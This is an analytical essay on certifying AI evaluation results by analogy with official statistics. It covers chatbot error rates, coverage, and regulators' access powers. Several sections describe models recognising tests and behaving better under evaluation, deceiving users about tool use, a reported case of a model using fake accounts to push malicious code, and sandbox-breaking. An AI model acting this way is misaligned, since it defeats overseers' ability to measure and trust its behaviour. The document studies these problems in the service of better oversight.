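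Recording the transformation matters because a sentence can quote a number that appears in its source and still be wrong. Mendoza and colleagues report that direct database access raised accuracy from 18% to 95%. The U.S. Digital Corps (2026), the fellowship programme that ran the pilot, announced an improvement of "95%", but accuracy rose by 77 percentage points, to more than five times its original level. A checker that only looked for the number 95 in the source would have approved the announcement.

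When a chatbot has to calculate a figure, it should run code and attach the code so that a checker can rerun it. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) found that models analysing complex statistical data were substantially more accurate when they ran code, and made large errors when they relied on reasoning alone.

### The OECD's argument about the information chain

Statistical offices have traditionally judged quality at the point of publication. In July 2026 the OECD argued that this is no longer enough, because quality is now a property of the whole information chain from the office to the user. When a user gets a figure through an AI system, the system selects, interprets and summarises it, and may drop the reference period, a revision footnote or the notes on method.

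Suppose a chatbot must choose the right series, use the right vintage, copy the number correctly and keep the necessary caveats, and has a 95% chance of doing each. If the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 81% of the time, even if the statistical office has made no mistakes.

The OECD cites a 2025 study in which Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted articles, 30 times each. ChatGPT did not mention a retraction in any of the 6,510 assessments. The OECD infers that discontinued or superseded statistical series might also circulate without a warning. This is plausible, since ChatGPT seems to have used a superseded figure in the GDP test. But statistical series differ from research articles in that a database can mark a value as withdrawn in a field that software reads automatically. A system like StatGPT could therefore warn the user every time, provided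 its designers make it check that field.

The OECD also cites a study in which AI retrieved information with 90.7% accuracy from a well-structured set of policy texts and 85.6% from a less structured set. This is weaker evidence that better metadata helps, because the two sets may have differed in other ways.

The OECD wants statistical offices to make their data easier for AI systems to use and to monitor how those systems restate it. They are well able to do the first. The international bodies that sponsor SDMX say they will investigate a Global Trusted Data Commons, which the IMF's statisticians imagine as a comprehensive index of official data that AI systems can use. Monitoring is harder, because a statistical office can't see private conversations or change a company's model. It could put a fixed set of questions to the main chatbots each month and publish the errors, but the developers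 would remain responsible for fixing them.

The OECD worries that official figures will remain free while the most convenient AI tools for reaching them charge for access, which would make public data harder to use. A certificate should therefore state which version of a tool it covers, because users of the free version can learn very little from an error rate measured on the paid one.

Nobody yet knows how AI intermediaries affect trust in official statistics. The OECD thinks that clear, conversational answers might increase it, but that users might lose the basis for trusting a figure if they can't see who produced it. An experiment could show people the same unemployment rate on the statistical office's website, in a chatbot's reply that names the office, and in a reply that doesn't. It should also include a chatbot reply that attributes a wrong figure to the office, and later tell readers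 about the error. This would test whether the chatbot's mistake makes them trust the office less.

### Claims with no official source

Many claims have no official series to check against, but a certifier can still check whether they agree with a chosen source, as Stanford HAI's news test did. Researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports, and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the BBC article. One question asked what share of the world's merchant mariners come from India. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%.

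The test can show only that the chatbot didn't find the report in question, not which of those figures is true. A certifier should therefore require the chatbot to name its source in the sentence, as in "The BBC's Hindi service reported a share of 7%". A checker can then confirm that the BBC published this figure without vouching for it. If good sources disagree, the chatbot should give both figures.

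More than 70% of the errors occurred because the systems failed to find a relevant source or relied on a different one. Accuracy averaged 79% in Hindi and about 90% in the other five regions. When the researchers asked for free-form answers, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. An error rate based on multiple-choice questions in English would therefore be too low for many users.

The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a false detail. GPT-5 answered only 19% of these questions correctly, and Grok 4 answered 70%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right answer only 55% of the time, so it sometimes flagged the false detail and still answered wrongly. People often misremember names and dates, so a certifier should include questions with false details in the sample.

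Average accuracy can also hide serious mistakes, even when the official source contains rules instead of figures. The Open Data Institute, a UK research organisation, checked models' answers to more than 22,000 questions about public services against the government's website. The models were generally accurate, but some answers were badly wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, produced the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order, which could lead a parent to see a lawyer unnecessarily. A certificate for this kind of advice should report the rates of harmful and minor errors separately.

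When nobody has measured the answer to a question, the chatbot should say so. A certifier can test this by including 100 questions with no known answer and counting how often the chatbot gives a number anyway.

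## Where the comparison with official statistics fails

When a chatbot quotes an official figure, a statistical office has already done the measuring. AI evaluators must measure a model themselves, under conditions that statistical offices seldom face. Some of these differences hardly affect a certificate, but others could make it badly misleading.

### Tests that change what they measure

AI developers study benchmarks and tune their models to do better on them, and a model may itself behave differently in a test. By contrast, a call from a survey interviewer doesn't change whether an unemployed person has a job.

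Tuning to a test is an old problem. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted in a later form, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more an indicator affects decisions, the more pressure people are under to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Argentina is an extreme case, because its government owed its creditors less when measured inflation was low.

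Police forces in England and Wales are a closer parallel to AI developers. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority removed the quality badge from police-recorded crime, after evidence that forces under pressure to cut crime were leaving offences out of their records. Inspectors later estimated that the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them. But a separate survey asks households which crimes they have suffered, and the police can't alter the answers. An AI evaluator can get a similar independent measure from questions that developers have never seen.

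New questions don't help if the model can tell it is being tested. Testing in 2026 by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models often suspect they are being tested, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues' *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Suppose a model gives unsafe replies 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 4% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 99% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, the evaluator will measure an unsafe rate of about 1.0%, however many questions the evaluator asks, while the rate in real use is about 3.9%.

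Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test didn't significantly change its results, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. An evaluator therefore can't correct for test awareness with a standard adjustment.

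Experts also disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested explains its behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. cheema complains that Anthropic publishes how often awareness influences its latest model, but almost nothing on how much the model's behaviour changes.

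Car regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were in a laboratory test and reduced their emissions until it ended. The EU now also tests cars on the road. Statistical practice offers good defences against developers who tune their models to a test, but none designed for a model that detects when it is being tested. Until evaluators can make tests hard to distinguish from real use, a certificate should describe its result as behaviour in tests.

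### No full count to revise towards

Once a year, BLS can compare its payroll survey with a nearly complete count of jobs. Nobody has a similarly complete record of what a model can do or how it will behave. The closest substitute is a record of what the model did after release.

OpenAI researchers tried using such records to check forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools, and then compared the estimates with real ChatGPT conversations. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

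The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5 model to the next, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For the types that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54%, close to chance, for predictions based on the difficult prompts.

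The forecasts were less good at predicting exact rates. Overall, they were about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor, and they beat that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories. The worst forecast was for cases where the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

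BLS compares its survey with insurance records, which come from a different source. Williams and colleagues used the same AI judges before and after release, so their later count can repeat the forecast's errors. If the judges missed half of all deceptive replies both times, the forecast and the outcome could match perfectly and both be half the true rate. OpenAI had already validated the judges, but people would need to check a random sample of the real conversations to rule this out.

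Incident reports are another possible source. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But like police crime records, incident reports include only what somebody noticed and chose to report, so the number of failures could be far higher than the number of reports.

Rare disasters are the hardest case. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it, yet a service with a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures. A later count would reveal the error only after the harm had happened.

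Statistical offices also work without a full count more often than the payroll example suggests. Nobody counts all the unemployed to check the monthly rate, and the UK accredits many series that have no such check. Evaluators can therefore still publish forecasts, compare them with later records and report how far off they were, but they can't promise that a serious error will eventually be found.

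### Sampling tasks from real use

Benchmark makers usually have nothing like the address list from which BLS samples households, but a record of what people ask a model can serve the same purpose.

To build their forecasts, Williams and colleagues picked users' messages at random from real ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each one and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, stripped of identifying details, across four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the method among the company's ways of measuring alignment, which roughly means whether a model behaves as intended.

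Using real conversations also makes tests harder to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

The sample still had coverage error. It left out business customers, software that connects directly to OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A certificate based on it should describe the population as the remaining ChatGPT users, just as BLS defines its population to exclude people in prison.

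A uniform sample is also inefficient when failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose 1% of conversations are about medicines, and a model makes dangerous mistakes in 2% of those and in one in 100,000 of the others. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about two mistakes, too few for a useful estimate. If the evaluator drew half the sample from conversations about medicines and half from the rest, it would contain about 100 mistakes. Weighting each half by its real share of all conversations would give the same overall rate on average, with a standard error about a third as large.

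Outside evaluators rarely have access to a developer's records, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Estimates of misbehaviour based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for those based on OpenAI's recent records. In 64% of cases, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better, compared with 50% by chance. This is accurate enough for a rough comparison but not for a certificate that gives a precise rate.

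AI agents are harder to test on old tasks because they read and change files that may no longer exist in the same form. The OpenAI researchers used a second model to imitate how those files and the agent's tools would respond, drawing on about 120,000 coding tasks from the company's staff. When the second model had little information, a checking model mistook the imitation for the real thing 11.6% of the time. When it could consult sources such as the original conversation and a copy of the code, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected if the checker were guessing. The checker was a GPT-5.4 model, so the agent under test might detect differences that the checker missed.

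Evaluators who can get recent records of real use can sample from them and apply much of statistical practice to claims about typical behaviour. Such samples are less useful for assessing a new ability that people have not yet tried to use. They also can't show whether a model would help a determined expert build a weapon, because testing that requires deliberately difficult questions.

### Powers to demand access

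Statistical offices can compel some people to answer. US households must by law complete the census, and UK businesses can be fined for ignoring certain ONS surveys. But many important surveys, including the UK Labour Force Survey, are voluntary, so the difference between statistical offices and AI evaluators in this respect is smaller than it first appears.

It has also become smaller in the EU. Article 92 of the AI Act, which gives the European Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office can use this power when a developer's information is insufficient or when a panel of scientists warns of systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including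 its source code. Developers that refuse face fines. A draft of the detailed rules also listed access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and to the computers that run it, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

This power belongs to the Commission, so a private evaluator can't use it to check a developer's advertised score. The European Commission's *Article 92* also limits the power to checking compliance with the Act and investigating systemic risks.

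American states have concentrated on disclosure and on auditors. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require transparency and safety frameworks as well as incident reports. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises two more that California added in September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not conduct audits covered by the law. Xinhua describes rules for auditors but mentions no duty for developers to admit them, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that developers must submit to audits.

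The UK relies on cooperation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute doesn't want to mandate requirements for developers. Voluntary arrangements can secure some access. OpenAI admitted four outside assessors when, as Mowshowitz notes, nobody was forcing it to, but the company negotiated the terms.

Outright refusal to be tested does little harm to individual certificates, because an untested model has none. It does more harm to an overview of the industry. Suppose six developers whose models give safe replies 95% of the time agree to testing, and four whose models do so 80% of the time refuse. The published average will be 95%, but the true average is 89%.

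For a certificate, partial access is more dangerous. A developer can show an evaluator only its best-behaved model, or only one stage of training, and still receive a certificate that looks complete. Statistical offices report nonresponse for this reason, and evaluators can likewise list every request the developer refused. Readers would then know what the evaluator asked for and didn't get, but the evidence would still be missing.

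### Reviews that outlast the model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Schenck's *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out* (2026). It announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.1 came in between, so the versions were about 11 weeks apart on average.

An assessment for UK accreditation takes months, and the regulator allows producers up to 12 months to fix a fault after a suspension. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release nearly five new model versions in those 12 months, or about one every 11 weeks. AI assessments are quicker but can still take longer than that. Transluce has agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI, and Apollo Research has agreed to spend four months there. METR's study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks.

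A model's behaviour can change a lot between minor versions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. A certificate stating how often Fable 5.1 blocked requests would badly mislead someone using Fable 5.2.

Users may not be talking to the model named on the certificate. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers with an older model, Opus 4.8. For blocked biology requests, it uses Opus 5. If Anthropic replaced either of these models, some of the answers Fable's users receive would change even though Fable had not. The certificate would have to cover the whole product and list every model in it.

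Certifiers could combine slow reviews with quick results, as UK accreditation of official statistics does. They could spend months examining an evaluator's questions, judges and staff. Once approved, the evaluator could test each new version of a model in days. Human checks of a few hundred replies would take up most of those days.

This works for routine measurements but less well for open-ended investigations, such as finding out whether a model has learned to hide its intentions, because investigators don't know in advance what they will need to examine. Older versions of a model often stay in use after a new release, so even a late certificate can help their users. Most of the statistical practice still applies, as long as the certificate states which version it covers and when it expires.

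### Evaluators that developers can choose

AI developers can often go to another evaluator if they dislike a result, but a finance minister can't get a more favorable national unemployment rate from a rival statistical office.

Credit-rating agencies show where this can lead. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings and can approach several agencies, so an agency that asks harder questions risks losing the work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their top rating to huge numbers of mortgage securities that later failed. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Competition for customers can't explain all of these bad ratings, because flawed models of the housing market were also partly responsible.

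In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. This comparison is only partly reassuring, since companies choose and pay their accountants too. Professional standards and liability restrain accountants, and California's register may eventually do something similar for AI auditors. But a developer could still pick the most lenient auditor on the register, because it excludes only those who fail to qualify.

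Competition also has benefits that a single office can't provide. If three evaluators independently test the same model and get 84%, 88% and 89%, readers get some idea of how much the result depends on who did the testing. When Argentina's statistics office published false inflation figures, rival estimates exposed them.

Statistical offices themselves have more competition than they used to. *The Future of National Statistical Organisations* (Rahman et al., 2025) warns that private firms can often deliver information faster. It advises offices to worry less about this competition and to make sure useful statistics follow the same principles, whoever produces them.

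AI evaluators could follow that advice by agreeing on common definitions and minimum standards while remaining separate organisations. Competition between them could then make certificates stronger if someone other than the developer assigned the evaluators, or if developers disclosed every evaluator they approached. Otherwise, a favourable certificate may show only that the developer looked until it found an evaluator willing to issue one.

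### Codes written for statistics

The last difference is in what the codes cover. *Assuring quality in the new data ecosystem*, a paper about the UN's quality framework, argues that such frameworks can't apply directly to data in general. It defines statistics as numbers that summarise many cases, and data as the material statisticians make them from.

The paper gives three main reasons. An office designs a statistic for particular uses, but people can reuse data for purposes that nobody predicted, so it is hard to judge whether the data is relevant. Offices study how their statistics change between the first estimate and later ones, but much data is created only once, and it isn't clear what a revision study of it would mean. Offices must also keep individual records confidential, but details about individuals often make data valuable to others.

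An AI evaluation result is a statistic by this definition because it summarises a model's performance on many tasks, so the codes fit it fairly well. An AI-generated claim is more like a single piece of data. A chatbot produces it once, for a purpose the developer doesn't know, and there may never be a second version to compare it with. Certifying a chatbot's overall error rate avoids most of this difficulty, since an error rate is a statistic.

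Confidentiality is a problem for both AI evaluators and statistical offices. Evaluators who sample real conversations need to protect users' privacy, but other experts may want to read the conversations to check a verdict. Statistical offices have long given approved researchers controlled access to sensitive records, and evaluators could copy those arrangements.

Much else carries over with adaptation. The paper says that accuracy, timeliness and comparability still matter for data too, and describes existing checks on tax records and other sources that statisticians didn't collect. It also cites De Broe and colleagues, who think the European principles can stay as they are, with new detail added beneath them.

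The paper argues more firmly that a statistical office shouldn't simply take on the job of promoting data use across society, because this would conflict with its existing role and could damage trust in official statistics. Rahman and his co-authors disagree, and see this wider role as part of the offices' future. A government that wants its statistical office to certify AI systems would face a similar choice. The office has relevant skills, but a dispute over a powerful company's model could weaken the trust its own figures depend on.

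### Ranking the differences

The ranking below applies to certificates for AI evaluation results. It is based on how far a careful certifier could repair the damage, or at least warn readers about it.

| Rank | Difference | Effect on a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can recognise tests | The result may be wrong by an unknown amount in either direction, and a larger test won't reveal it |
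| 2 | No full, independent later count | A serious error may stay hidden until it causes harm |
| 3 | Access depends on consent | The developer limits the evidence, though the certificate can list what it refused |
| 4 | Developers choose evaluators | The verdict may come from the most lenient one, unless somebody else assigns the evaluator |
| 5 | Benchmarks lack a defined population | The certificate has to make a narrower claim, or the evaluator has to sample from real use |
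| 6 | Models change quickly | The result goes out of date, but a version number and expiry date tell readers when |
| 7 | The codes were written for statistics | Little, because an evaluation result is a statistic |

Developers' tuning would rank much lower than test recognition, since new questions can expose it. The last difference would rank several places higher for certificates that cover individual AI-generated claims.

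The order of the third and fourth is debatable. A lenient evaluator with full access could do more harm than a strict one with limited access, because the strict one can tell readers what is missing.

The top three are also connected. Recent records of real use would let evaluators check their forecasts after release and build tests that are harder to recognise, but developers hold those records. Access to a model's source code or weights would not supply them. Giving evaluators a legal right to draw a random sample of conversations, with strict protection for users, would therefore strengthen certificates more than faster reviews or better codes of practice.
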